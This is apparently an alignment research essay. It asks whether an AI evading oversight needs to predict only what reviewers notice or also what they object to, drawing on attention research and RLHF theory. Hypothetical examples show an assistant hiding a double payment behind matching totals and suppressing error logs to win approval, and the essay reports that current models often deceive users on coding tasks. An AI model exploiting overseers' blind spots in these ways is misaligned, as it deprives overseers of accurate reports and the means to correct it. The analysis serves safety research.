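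In another experiment from the same study, a red line flashed up for a fifth of a second, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers asked this group which side the line had been on, 63.6% answered correctly, where guessing would give 50%. People seem to take in more than they report, partly because they are cautious about saying they saw something. So a reviewer who honestly says she noticed nothing odd might still remember something useful if a colleague asks her a specific question. A detection model based only on what reviewers report would leave this out, although the effect is too small for an investigation to rely on.

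None of these experiments involves objecting. The observers counted the passes they were told to count. The results are good evidence that what people look for affects what they notice, but they don't establish that people look for what worries them. The closest evidence that Simons and Chabris report comes from earlier work by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who found that people typically notice their own name even when they aren't expecting it, but tend to miss it if one letter is changed. So what something means to a person can affect whether they notice it, even when they aren't searching for it.

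An AI that knows what people are looking for also has some idea of what they will miss. In 2010 Daniel Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. He recounts in Smithsonian magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that they watched for it so closely that they missed other unexpected events, such as the curtain behind the players changing colour. A reviewer looking for invoices from somebody's brother-in-law may likewise be more likely than usual to miss a wrong account number.

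### Experts who miss what they would object to

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe reported that expertise didn't prevent inattentional blindness in radiologists, who know their material far better than students watching a basketball game. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and added a picture of a gorilla to some of the scans. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

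*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) recounts that the radiologists still did better than the untrained comparison group, none of whom saw the gorilla. But it argues that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. So it is hard to say in general whether an AI should expect an expert overseer to notice more than a layperson would.

The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) identified five papers on radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. Radiologists might not be expected to look out for a harmless object like a gorilla in a lung scan, but they would certainly want to know about a breast mass. If a radiologist misses one because she is looking for something else, a system could not have predicted the miss from even a complete account of what she cares about. It would also have needed to know what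 she was looking for in that scan.

Training can bring what people notice closer to what they would object to. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes how radiologists learn to detect *incidental findings*, problems that may matter to the patient but are not what the scan was for. Radiologists don't usually find these by chance, and may have search strategies designed to detect them. The profession has decided that certain things matter and has taught its members where to look for them. In a profession like that, members' search habits reveal something about what the profession considers important, though an AI could learn the habits from a textbook without understanding why they exist.

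### When the target is rare

People miss a target more often when it rarely appears, even if they are looking for it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

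The effect is a problem for the second view. A screener objects to a gun in a suitcase just as strongly whether guns turn up every hour or once in a career, but she is much more likely to miss one when they are rare. An AI that predicted what she notices from her objections alone would overestimate how much she notices. It would also need data on how often guns turn up, which it could get without any information about why people fear them.

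The effect has also been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

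One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter T among letter Ls. Each person did 1,420 searches, with the T present in 10% of them for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses of the remaining 60 participants, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups. They had expected it to explain only part of the effect, and they describe the result as a surprise.

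If boredom is the main cause, concern might help by keeping people's minds on the search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people looking for several targets at once can give some more priority than others, and that rewards reduce the effect of rarity. The study with false feedback found that motivation reduces it too. In these experiments, people found more when finding something mattered more to them, which supports the idea that worry leads people to search better. But a reward for spotting a shape on a screen is very different from an overseer's fear that the AI has paid the wrong people.

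*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a more realistic study, in which Pammer and colleagues showed drivers photographs of roads for a second and a half each and asked whether it was safe to drive there. When a photograph unexpectedly included a child running towards the road, 10% of drivers failed to report the child, even though they were looking for danger. When it included an adult or child standing close by the road, more than half missed them. This difference fits the second view, since a running child is more frightening, but the running child may also be easier to see.

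### Looking at a thing and recognising it

In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, an eye-tracking preprint from August, Deng (2026) used an experiment on AI-edited photographs to distinguish looking at an edit from recognising it. Fifty-nine participants each viewed 60 pictures online and judged whether AI had modified them, while their webcams recorded roughly where they looked. Some pictures were unedited. The rest had an edit that was small (5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and plausible or implausible. In one picture, a small edit replaced a dog with a cat (plausible) or a toaster (implausible), and a large one replaced a bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard.

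The size of an edit mainly affected attention. Viewers spent about 16% of their time looking at the small edits and 60% looking at the large ones, partly because a large area is harder to avoid. Relative to their size, the small edits drew more attention. The plausibility of an edit made no detectable difference to how much people looked at it.

Plausibility mainly affected whether viewers recognised an edit. In the fitted model, the odds of a correct judgement were roughly twice as high for implausible edits, and viewers were less likely to look straight at one and still take the picture for genuine. Size affected these judgements too, but more weakly. After Deng corrected for running twelve statistical tests, only three effects remained significant: size on attention, plausibility on correct judgements, and plausibility on missed edits.

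People can recognise that an edit is fake without objecting to it. Someone who spots the toaster may find it funny. Deng makes a similar point about online platforms' labels for AI-edited pictures, which are the same whether a photographer removed a stray object or someone invented a whole scene. The experiment didn't measure objections.

To predict recognition, a system would have to know what people expect to find in a bedroom, which means knowing what they think is normal rather than what they would mind. The reviewer would stop at a payment to a circus because she doesn't expect one in the accounts, but she might be happy with it once she remembers the summer party. She may also look straight at a second payment of the same invoice, which she would object to if she recognized it, and pass over it because the supplier and the amount are familiar.

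The results are provisional because the sample was small and webcams measure gaze less precisely than laboratory equipment. The statistical models also allowed for differences between participants but not for every difference between pictures, which can make effects look more certain than they are. The participants knew they were looking for AI edits, so the study didn't measure how often they would have noticed one while doing something else.

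### Predicting attention from records of attention

Someone who thinks a detection model is enough can accept that worries direct attention and still reject the third step of the argument. An AI might predict where people look from records of where they have looked before, with no account of why they looked there, just as a bus company can predict how many people will board at eight on a Monday without knowing where any of them works.

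Deng tested something close to this by training a neural network to generate the path a viewer's eyes would take across a picture, given the picture and the location of the edit. The network's predictions of how much viewers would explore each edit had a correlation of between 0.77 and 0.82 with the real figures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Part of that correlation came from separating large edits from small ones. Among edits of the same size and plausibility, the correlations in one analysis were between 0.44 and 0.63.

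The same predicted eye movements were less useful for predicting which edits viewers would look at and still miss. The correlation was 0.55 when the network was given plausibility information and 0.52 without it. A simple formula using only the edit's size and plausibility reached 0.48. The network's advantage is small, and it might shrink further on other people, because Deng tested it on a single fixed group of about a dozen participants. A record of gaze seems to be much better for predicting what people will look at than what they will recognise.

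Program code is closer to the material that overseers of AI systems actually review. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a language model on eye-tracking records from three studies of programmers. It predicts the share of a reader's time that goes to each word, and it makes the same prediction for every reader. The table compares its correlations with those between one programmer and the others in the same study:

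| Task | Model and programmers | One programmer and the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Describing Java code within whole projects** (10 programmers) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| **Describing single Java functions** (10 professionals) | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| **Finding bugs in C programs** (21 programmers) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

In two of the three studies, the model predicted programmers' attention better than another programmer's attention did. Su and McMillan explain that the model estimates what people do on average, while any one person has their own habits. The model's input also included the words that programmers' eyes had rested on, so it only had to predict how they divided their time among those words. That is easier than predicting which words they would look at.

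These results support the reply up to a point, since the model has no information about programmers' worries. But it did worst on finding bugs, the task most like oversight, and the programmers also agreed least with each other on that task. This may be because people looking for bugs have different suspicions, or, as Su and McMillan suggest, because the C programs contained shorter and less meaningful words.

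The programmers' purpose also affected the predictions, although the model didn't represent it. Su and McMillan trained a separate version for each study, and everyone in a study had the same task, so the version for the bug study didn't need to represent that its readers were looking for bugs. If one of them started checking the code for stolen passwords instead, the model couldn't use the records to predict how her attention would change.

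In another test, a version of the model predicted the next five words that programmers would look at as they read. It got about 22% of them right, while two small general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, got 4% and 5%. So even with records of attention, predicting where someone will look from moment to moment is still hard.

### One map for everybody

A system that predicts what the average viewer will notice might still be wrong about a particular overseer. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, Sirotkina (2026) tested six computer models of visual attention, each of which produces a single map of where people will look in an image. Sirotkina compared these maps with eye-tracking data from 27,384 people, including 2,993 US adults who viewed news pictures at home.

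The single map was about equally good at predicting where different groups looked. Old and young viewers, Black and white viewers, and people with different political views mostly looked at the same parts of a picture. A map built from one group's gaze predicted that group's gaze only marginally better than a map built from everybody's.

The maps did not capture how long people looked, which differed between groups by up to 36%. Museum visitors over 75, for instance, looked at each place 23% longer than visitors aged 19 to 34. When Sirotkina cut every viewing off at 1.7 seconds, about as long as people look at a post on a phone, the slower groups had reached 8% to 17% fewer of the five places the map ranked highest. An AI that used such a map to predict where a hurried reviewer would look could correctly predict what she would look at first but misjudge how far she would get.

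The political comparison fits poorly with the view that worries direct attention. The pictures were about immigration, gun control, the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and LGBTQ+ rights, so Democrats and Republicans presumably objected to different things in them. But both groups looked at largely the same places. On pictures covering all four topics, viewers who leaned Republican spent about 20% longer on each place, but on the immigration pictures alone the gap was only 2%.

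This result may not carry over to overseers, because these viewers had five seconds per picture and nothing to check. The webcams were also imprecise, typically off by about an eighth of the picture's width, which could hide differences in which detail people looked at. The study does suggest that when people only glance at something, its appearance may predict where they look better than their opinions do. An investigator chooses where to look, so worries could affect what they look at much more.

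Programs can also learn differences between viewers from records. Sirotkina trained a program to tell museum visitors over 55 from young adults using only the timing of their gaze. Given one visitor from each group, it identified the older one 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a program that used only where they looked. An AI with enough records of one reviewer could presumably learn her pace and habits too, without learning what she cares about.

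### How much knowledge of concerns is enough

The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate what an overseer is searching for from why she is searching for it. Let *L* be the list of things she is currently looking for. Then, roughly:

**chance of noticing a fact = N(the fact, L, working conditions)**

**L = G(her concerns, her instructions, what she has recently learned)**

Working conditions include how busy a person is and how often the thing they are looking for appears. In the basketball experiment, 64% of observers noticed the unexpected event when they only counted passes, compared with 45% when they counted bounced and thrown passes separately.

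While *L* stays the same, a system can learn *N* from records of what she noticed, without *G*. *L* stays the same for the programmers who all had the same task, and for the reviewer who compares totals every month. Her list might contain only "totals that differ". If she becomes a little more careful, it might also include "any payment over $5,000" and "suppliers with no address". The list gives an AI some information about her concerns, because they shaped it. But it doesn't show what she would excuse, such as the pending $240, or how she would feel about things that aren't on it, such as the double payment.

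For a known overseer with stable habits, a list of what she looks for may be enough to predict what she will notice, provided the AI also knows her workload and what she expects to see. The claim that predicting what people notice *requires* knowing what they object to is too strong for this case.

The view is much more plausible when the search changes in response to what the overseer learns. ISA 320 requires auditors to revise their threshold during an audit if they learn something that would have led them to set a different one at the start. Suppose they find that a manager has hidden a small loss to protect his bonus. They may now look at everything that affects the bonus, including amounts they would have ignored a day earlier. We could predict this change from knowing that they are worried about a dishonest manager, but not from a list of what they were looking for the day before.

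That understanding can still be fairly shallow. The AI has to know which discoveries would alarm the auditors and what they would check next. But as the kinds of news an overseer might respond to multiply, storing each reaction separately becomes less practical, and a general model of what she objects to becomes more useful. A general model also helps when a new reviewer takes over the books, because the AI has no record of her and can rely only on what it knows about what people who check accounts tend to worry about.

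## The view that a capable AI learns both models anyway

An AI can learn a good deal about people who check accounts from text alone, because so much has been written about the job. Press coverage of the Post Office's Horizon software explains how false shortfalls went unrecognised for years, and how angry people were once they understood. Training a language model to predict such text rewards it for learning both what people notice and what they object to. The same is true of inquiry reports and court judgments, and of crime novels, whose plots often depend on what somebody fails to notice.

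If a capable AI learns both models anyway, it may hardly matter whether a detection model is enough for evasion. An AI that has read much of what people have published would have both models before anyone assigned it bookkeeping.

A capable AI also needs an objection model to be of much use. Suppose the owner of the small firm tells her assistant to get supplier payments under control. She doesn't add that it mustn't simply stop paying people, because she expects it to know. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes this in terms of information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways an AI might behave, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. A general preference for plans with little impact supplies only a few bits. Picking out behaviour that people would be glad of takes a great many, and an AI that has them and interprets them correctly must understand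 people very well.

"Capable" here has to mean capable of general work for people. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, and neither needs to know what anyone objects to. Text is also an incomplete source for a model of what humans would notice, because it describes only the oversights that somebody eventually caught. No court judgment describes an embezzlement that nobody discovered, though a manual that tells reviewers to compare totals does give a reader some idea of what reviewers will miss.

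### AI without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue that more researchers should try to build AI that models people as little as possible. In their example, an AI designs a city's transit system and people judge the design. They want the judges' verdict to be an independent audit, and they argue that it becomes less independent when the AI has a model of the judges.

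Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each of two systems draws up 100 designs, of which 30 are good:

| | System that knows only about transit | System that also models the judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Good designs that look good** | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| **Bad designs that look good** | 7 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| **Share of good-looking designs that are good** | 79% | 33% |

The judges are equally careful in both columns, but their approval is much weaker evidence when the system has a model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Modelling people raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement of the people who audit them.

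Kumar and Garrabrant treat human models as a single thing, but knowledge of what judges notice probably damages an audit more than knowledge of what they object to. A system that knew only that passengers hate long waits would have reason to design a network with short ones. If it also knew that the judges read the average waiting time and skip the figures for the outer suburbs, it could leave those suburbs with one train an hour. Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about manipulation is also largely about what people fail to notice. They write that a good psychological model would help a system infer people's likely mistakes and "what loopholes we might overlook".

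Knowing what people object to carries a different risk. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a bug that reverses a system's objective, which would be worse if the objective came from human preferences than if it were about solving puzzles. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

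Leaving out human models wouldn't make audits fully independent either. If people reject odd-looking designs and adjust the system until the oddness disappears, they may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

They also admit that it is unclear how to get useful work from such a system. Somebody would have to specify each task so fully that the system had nothing important to guess, and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, but the best-known systems since then have learned from text.

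### Where Garrabrant and Shah disagree

Shah accepts most of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning but not their conclusion. He argues that an AI without human models would be so much less useful that somebody would build one with them anyway. Holding back would be feasible only if global coordination were very strong or one developer had a large enough lead. He would rather accept that AI systems will model people and work out how to deal with it.

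Garrabrant and Shah discussed this at length in 2021, and their disagreement turned out to be narrower. Both thought that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and that doing without human models probably wouldn't work. Garrabrant still wanted more people to try it, because no other plan satisfied him.

His main reason had changed since the essay, and was now that overseers could learn only so much by looking inside a system. With years of effort, he thought, they might learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was thinking about people to manipulate them or for a legitimate purpose. Shah agreed that this would be harder but was much more optimistic about oversight. This is their main disagreement, because whether a system's knowledge of people is a manageable risk depends on how well oversight can work.

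Shah first claimed that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. Garrabrant changed his mind on one point by arguing that overseers give a system a lot of information about themselves when they comment on how it reached its results, and not only on the results. Shah accepted this for a system that does physics, where he guessed that such comments might multiply the information about people by ten (a number he said he had made up). For sales or marketing, he put the increase at about 1%, because the task itself already provides a lot of information about people.

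Bookkeeping probably lies somewhere between physics and marketing. If the reviewer writes "Why did you split this payment?", the assistant learns that she looked at that payment and that splitting it bothered her. Closer oversight can therefore improve both the assistant's model of what she notices and its model of what she objects to.

Shah also doubted that a system far more intelligent than people would stay ignorant of them. If it had goals, it might seek resources, start learning about the outside world and quickly come to understand the people in it. Garrabrant didn't want to rely forever on systems ignorant of people either.

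### Withholding one model

The ideal assistant might know that paying an invoice twice is wrong without knowing which payments the reviewer opens. Firms try something similar with their staff when they publish their expense rules but don't reveal which claims they will check.

In 2021 Paul Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI, or hiding details of how they train it. He worried that training might produce something like the human simulator in the diamond vault example rather than a system that answers honestly. A system that knew nothing about people would have no existing model of them to reuse, so it might answer honestly instead.

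Christiano thought that some information about people would always leak, and that this could favour a system that predicts their answers over one that tries to answer honestly. Even a little of this information helps the first system, but it may not help the second. Training might then produce something between the two.

His other objection applies even if a system learns nothing about people from other sources, because training it to answer questions gives it enough information to infer how people see the world. Suppose the vault's owners answer "yes, it's there" whenever the video shows a diamond, and "no" whenever the pedestal is bare. After enough examples, the system could work out what they infer from a video. Nobody can withhold those answers, because the system learns from them.

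Calvin McCarter's entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest, which earned an honourable mention, proposed making the reporter "mind-blind" by penalising it for containing knowledge of how people would answer. One network learns to predict what a person would answer, and a second, the detector, learns to predict the first network's internal activity from the reporter's. Training rewards the reporter for correct answers and penalises it whenever the detector succeeds. McCarter penalises what the reporter's internal state contains because a reporter could pretend to be bad at predicting people.

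The organisers' objection about scrambling applies here too. If unscrambling the reporter's model of people is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, the detector will not find the model, and the reporter will keep it without being penalised.

Checking whether an AI is ignorant of facts about people is difficult in any case. An examiner might train another program to extract those facts from the AI's internal states, but the program could learn them during its own training, so its success would not show that the AI knew them. If the AI's knowledge of a random secret were being tested, the examiner could repeat the experiment with different secrets and see whether the program's answers changed to match. The same check isn't possible for facts about people, because nobody can repeat the training in a world where people are different.

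Teaching an AI one model without the other is harder still, because the same sentence often contains information about both. "Nobody spotted the second payment until the supplier rang, and the owner was furious" shows both what people missed and what they objected to. Removing every such sentence would remove much of what people have written about mistakes. An AI that learned only one model could also use it to guess at the other, since what worries auditors affects what they look for.

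Withholding particular facts, such as which 20 of this month's 400 payments the reviewer will open, is more realistic. Christiano was wary of any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He was more hopeful about having other AI systems take part in training, to make the process too complex for the AI to reason about. He compared that to hiding a secret key in cryptography, as opposed to hiding how the code works. A fresh random choice of payments every month resembles a key because the assistant can know everything about how auditors think and still not know whether the reviewer will open the double payment.

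### Having a model and using it

If asked, the assistant that always pays on the last permitted day might readily say that the joiner would mind waiting so long for his money. But it may not use that knowledge when it sets the payment date. Training may have rewarded late payment because it keeps money in the firm's account, and the assistant may never connect paying late with the joiner's objection.

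Even if every capable AI has both models, a particular act of evasion may depend on only one of them. To hide the double payment, the assistant might use only its knowledge that the reviewer compares totals. Someone searching its reasoning would then find no thoughts about her disapproval, even though the assistant could describe that disapproval well.

Knowing what people generally object to is also different from knowing what these overseers object to. An AI can learn from text that firms dislike paying twice, but not that this reviewer would let a second payment stand as an advance if the supplier were a friend in trouble, or that she is much stricter about travel costs than about software. The assistant has to learn such things from her, or guess.

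People's objections also conflict, and a model trained on many people's writing learns many sets of them. In one anecdotal example, a reader commenting on *Dialogue* (davidad and Alfour, 2026), discussed below, reports that earlier versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian. The AI has to work out whose objections apply. If it guesses wrong, it could hide something its overseer would have accepted or reveal something she won't accept.

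### Finding human values in an AI's knowledge

Some researchers hope to find the part of an AI's knowledge of people that represents human values and make the system act on it. John Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that a model of the real world with enough predictive power must have human values embedded in it, because people are part of what it has to predict. On this view, the main difficulty is finding the values in the model, not learning them.

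A capable AI could learn both models in a form that nobody can use. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers a model that simulates every molecule in some humans. It would contain everything there is to know about their values, but only in the same way that the physical people do, so somebody searching the simulation would be no better off than somebody studying the people. Alignment by default therefore depends on values being a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different systems would arrive at because it summarises the world efficiently, as "tree" does. This is easier to believe of the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than of the caring itself. Wentworth gave only about a 10% chance that alignment would come about by default in this way.

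*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* turns the hope into a procedure that assumes researchers will have excellent tools for reading an AI's internal states. They would first find the AI's concept of human values, or of another suitable target such as what the user intends. Then they would find the process the AI uses to search for plans and direct it at that concept.

One danger is that researchers find a neighbouring concept, such as "what people will rate highly". People usually rate highly what they value, so the two concepts agree in most cases. They differ where people would object to something but won't notice it, so the bookkeeper's double payment would make a good test. The payment should count as bad under a concept of what the reviewer values, but as fine under a concept of her approval, as long as the totals match. But researchers can run this test only with faults they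 already know about.

An AI with a clear concept of human values might still be poor at working out which actions serve them in the long run, if its planning has adapted to a different aim. Suppose a chess program relies on a table of which endgames are won, and somebody changes its aim to having as many pawns as possible. The program can represent the new aim accurately, but the table no longer helps the program achieve it.

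Researchers have begun to look for particular values in current models. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), Jin, Li and colleagues interpret how a language model encodes a value internally, then change the relevant activity so that the model expresses that value consistently. This is a more modest aim than finding everything people would object to on reflection.

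According to the argument from deception, we should expect an AI to contain knowledge of human values because a deceiver would need it. But if training on human text produces a good objection model, an AI may have one whether or not it ever deceives anyone. Finding the model would then not be evidence of deception, and people could hope to use it even if deception didn't require it.

An AI that learned with little human text, for instance one that learned to run a warehouse by trial and error in a simulation, might not learn both models. If it could avoid correction by predicting only where inspectors look, it might never learn what they value, and researchers who searched it for human values might find nothing.

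### Whether language models have grasped what is good

The most optimistic recent version of this view comes from davidad (David Dalrymple), who directs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA. In a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns to slow AI progress, davidad claims that language models began to grasp a natural abstraction of what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whereas earlier models had only mirrored human values. He thinks it is possible in principle to build a brilliant strategist with no moral understanding, but argues that in practice the most efficient way to get strategic ability involves learning basically all human concepts and making them more coherent.

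His argument depends on the order of training. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he emphasises that today's leading models processed human literature before they began to optimise for goals. AlphaZero optimised from the start, and he regards it as a compelling example of how to build a cold, amoral optimiser. He thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to give a language model the same moral understanding through rewards alone.

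Alfour replies that neither people nor language models have discovered such an abstraction. If they had, he would expect whole classes of moral problems to have agreed solutions, as whole classes of integrals do in mathematics. He thinks a language model can understand "our understanding of Good" more easily than it can understand good itself. As models get better at this, he argues, their failures become harder to notice. He fears something close to an AI with a good detection model and a good model of people's immediate objections, but a poor model of what they would object to on reflection.

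The two agree about much of what current models do. davidad accepts that they often try to deceive their users, especially when writing code, and he blames training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. He argues that a model can do this and still have grasped the concept, just as a student who understands calculus can make mistakes in an exam. A commenter on the dialogue suggests instead that a model may know what good means and not care. Such a model could still give excellent answers to questions about what is good.

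The evidence for davidad's claim is hard to assess because most of it comes from talking to the models. He says existing benchmarks capture the quality poorly, but people with over a thousand hours' experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* presents this as a dilemma. Either the models have fooled someone who understands the risks unusually well, or davidad is right and the technical problem of alignment is basically solved. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that davidad is right about what the models know but wrong about how they will use it.

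A conversation can't easily show whether a model cares about anything it says. If the model can predict both what a person would notice and what would trouble her, two hours of talk may go equally well either way. Similarly, Alfour thinks that when people keep challenging a model over ever subtler deceptions until they stop finding any, it is more likely that they can't notice the remaining ones than that the model has stopped deceiving them.

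This is the transit judges' problem again, because the model is tested by the person's judgement, which it has learned to predict. Although davidad is far more hopeful than Alfour, he also wants some people to remain uninfluenced by language models, so that they can help decide whether to approve the models' idea of what is good.

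## What feedback reveals when overseers see only part of what happens

An AI learns about its overseers mainly from their feedback, such as which statements they sign and which they send back. Overseers can give feedback only on what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences mathematically.

They analyse *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method companies have used to train ChatGPT, Claude and many other chatbots. People compare pairs of results and pick the better one, and a program learns to predict their choices. Training then rewards the AI for results the program rates highly. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF assumed that the people comparing results see everything that happened.

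### Events, observations, beliefs and values

The model has four ingredients, shown here with invented numbers for the bookkeeping reviewer:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bookkeeping case |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | a course of events, including everything the AI did | all of a month's payments |
| **O(s)** | what the overseer observes of it | the ledger total and the bank total |
| **B** | the probabilities she gives to the courses of events that could lie behind an observation | if the totals match, 98% that the assistant paid every invoice once and 2% that it paid one twice |
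| **G** | the value she would put on a course of events if she knew all of it | 10 if it paid every invoice once, −40 if it paid one twice |

A detection model would have to predict O and B, since what overseers notice includes what they infer. An objection model would have to predict G, or at least which courses of events have a low G.

The reviewer can't respond to G(s) itself, because she doesn't know which *s* happened. She can only average over the possibilities, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Lang and colleagues write this average for an observation *o* as (B·G)(o). When the totals match, it is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−40) = 9. The *apparent value* of a course of events is the average for whatever observation it produces:

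**G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))**

Lang and colleagues assume that people usually pick the result with the higher apparent value, and more reliably when the difference is larger. They accept that real people don't choose this neatly, but expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which result is best. It then trains the AI to maximize the apparent value.

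### Courses of events that look the same

Let *s* be a month in which the assistant pays every invoice once, and *s′* a month in which it pays one twice. The totals match in both, so O(s) = O(s′), and therefore:

**G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′) = (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′)) = 0**

This holds for any G. If the reviewer minded double payments ten times as much, at −400, the apparent value of both months would fall from 9 to 1.8. An AI choosing between them doesn't need an objection model, or even to know B. It only needs to know that the two months look the same to her, because then no objection she might have can make one look worse than the other.

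This is an exact version of the view that predicting what people notice is enough. But her feedback doesn't favour either month, so it gives the assistant no reason to pay twice, and something else has to determine whether the assistant does.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) consider a system whose objective includes only some of the things people value. In their model, everything people value draws on the same limited resources, so the system can improve what its objective counts by taking resources from what it leaves out. They give conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes people's overall situation arbitrarily bad. Letting people revise the objective along the way can lead to better results, but they can only add something once they realise it is missing.

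Feedback can also fail to single out the best action when that action carries a risk. Suppose the assistant can phone suppliers to confirm their bank details before paying them. This is best for the firm, but it occasionally takes so long that the monthly statement is late. The assistant could also pay without phoning, which never causes a delay, or deliberately file late. The reviewer sees only whether the statement is on time. If her feedback favours punctual statements, paying without phoning scores highest. If it favours late ones, deliberately filing late does. No way of rating punctual and late statements makes phoning the single best choice. Lang and colleagues prove this for an abstract case with the same structure, assuming only that when a person chooses between two results, the probabilities of choosing each add up to one.

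### The verdict predictor

When two results look different to the overseer, an AI can't rely on the equality above. The assistant has to predict that she will sign if the totals differ by a pending $240, but send the statement back if they differ by $600. It therefore needs to know the value of (B·G)(o) for each observation, or at least which observation has the higher value.

A verdict predictor can supply this without separating B from G, because it only has to learn one number for each observation. The program that RLHF trains on people's choices is a predictor of this kind. Suppose two reviewers each find a supplier with no address in the accounts. One thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier is fake and would value that at −90. The other thinks the chance is 50% but would value it at only −10. If both value a real supplier at 10, the averages are:

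**0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0**

**0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0**

A verdict predictor trained on either reviewer would learn the same number, zero. The reviewers' valuations differ only once someone proves that the supplier is fake, when the first reviewer's drops to −90 and the second's to −10. An AI could not have predicted from the zero alone which valuation to expect.

So a verdict predictor works well as long as overseers keep making the kinds of observation it learned from. A later inspection changes O. If an outside auditor examines individual payments in December, the month with the double payment no longer looks like the others, and a predictor trained on totals has no examples of how people react to individual payments. An AI with separate models of what overseers notice and what they object to could predict that the auditor will see both payments and that he will object. If there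 is even a small chance of such an inspection, the expected difference between the two months depends on G.

### When the log is silent

Hiding something can also leave a gap that people notice. In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs graphics card drivers on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package for running calculations on the card) with normal logging, or try to install it while keeping any error messages out of the log.

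If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. Stopping is worth 1 to the user, a successful installation 11 and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where *r* is how much she minds the hiding on top of the failure. If *h* is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent, the silent log has an apparent value of:

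**(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)**

A failed installation therefore looks better hidden than visible whenever this is above −4, which means whenever **h < 5/(5 + r)**. The suspicion needed to make hiding unprofitable depends on how much she minds it:

| How much she minds the hiding (r) | Suspicion above which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|
| **0** | no level short of certainty is enough |
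| **1** | 83% |
| **5** | 50% |
| **20** | 20% |

To tell whether leaving an error out of the log would earn a better verdict, an AI would need to know both how suspicious the overseer is and how much she dislikes hidden errors. Alternatively, it would need a verdict predictor trained on enough logs that report no errors.

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, *h* is 50% and *r* is 1, the three options compare as follows:

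| | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop after the drivers** | 1 | −2 |
| **Try CUDA with normal logging** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Try CUDA with errors suppressed** | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF picks the last option, although the user would be better off with the second.

More suspicion from the user doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, but the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 but appears to her to be worth −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 and appears so to her. Because she distrusts the silent log, training now favours an open attempt that will probably fail.

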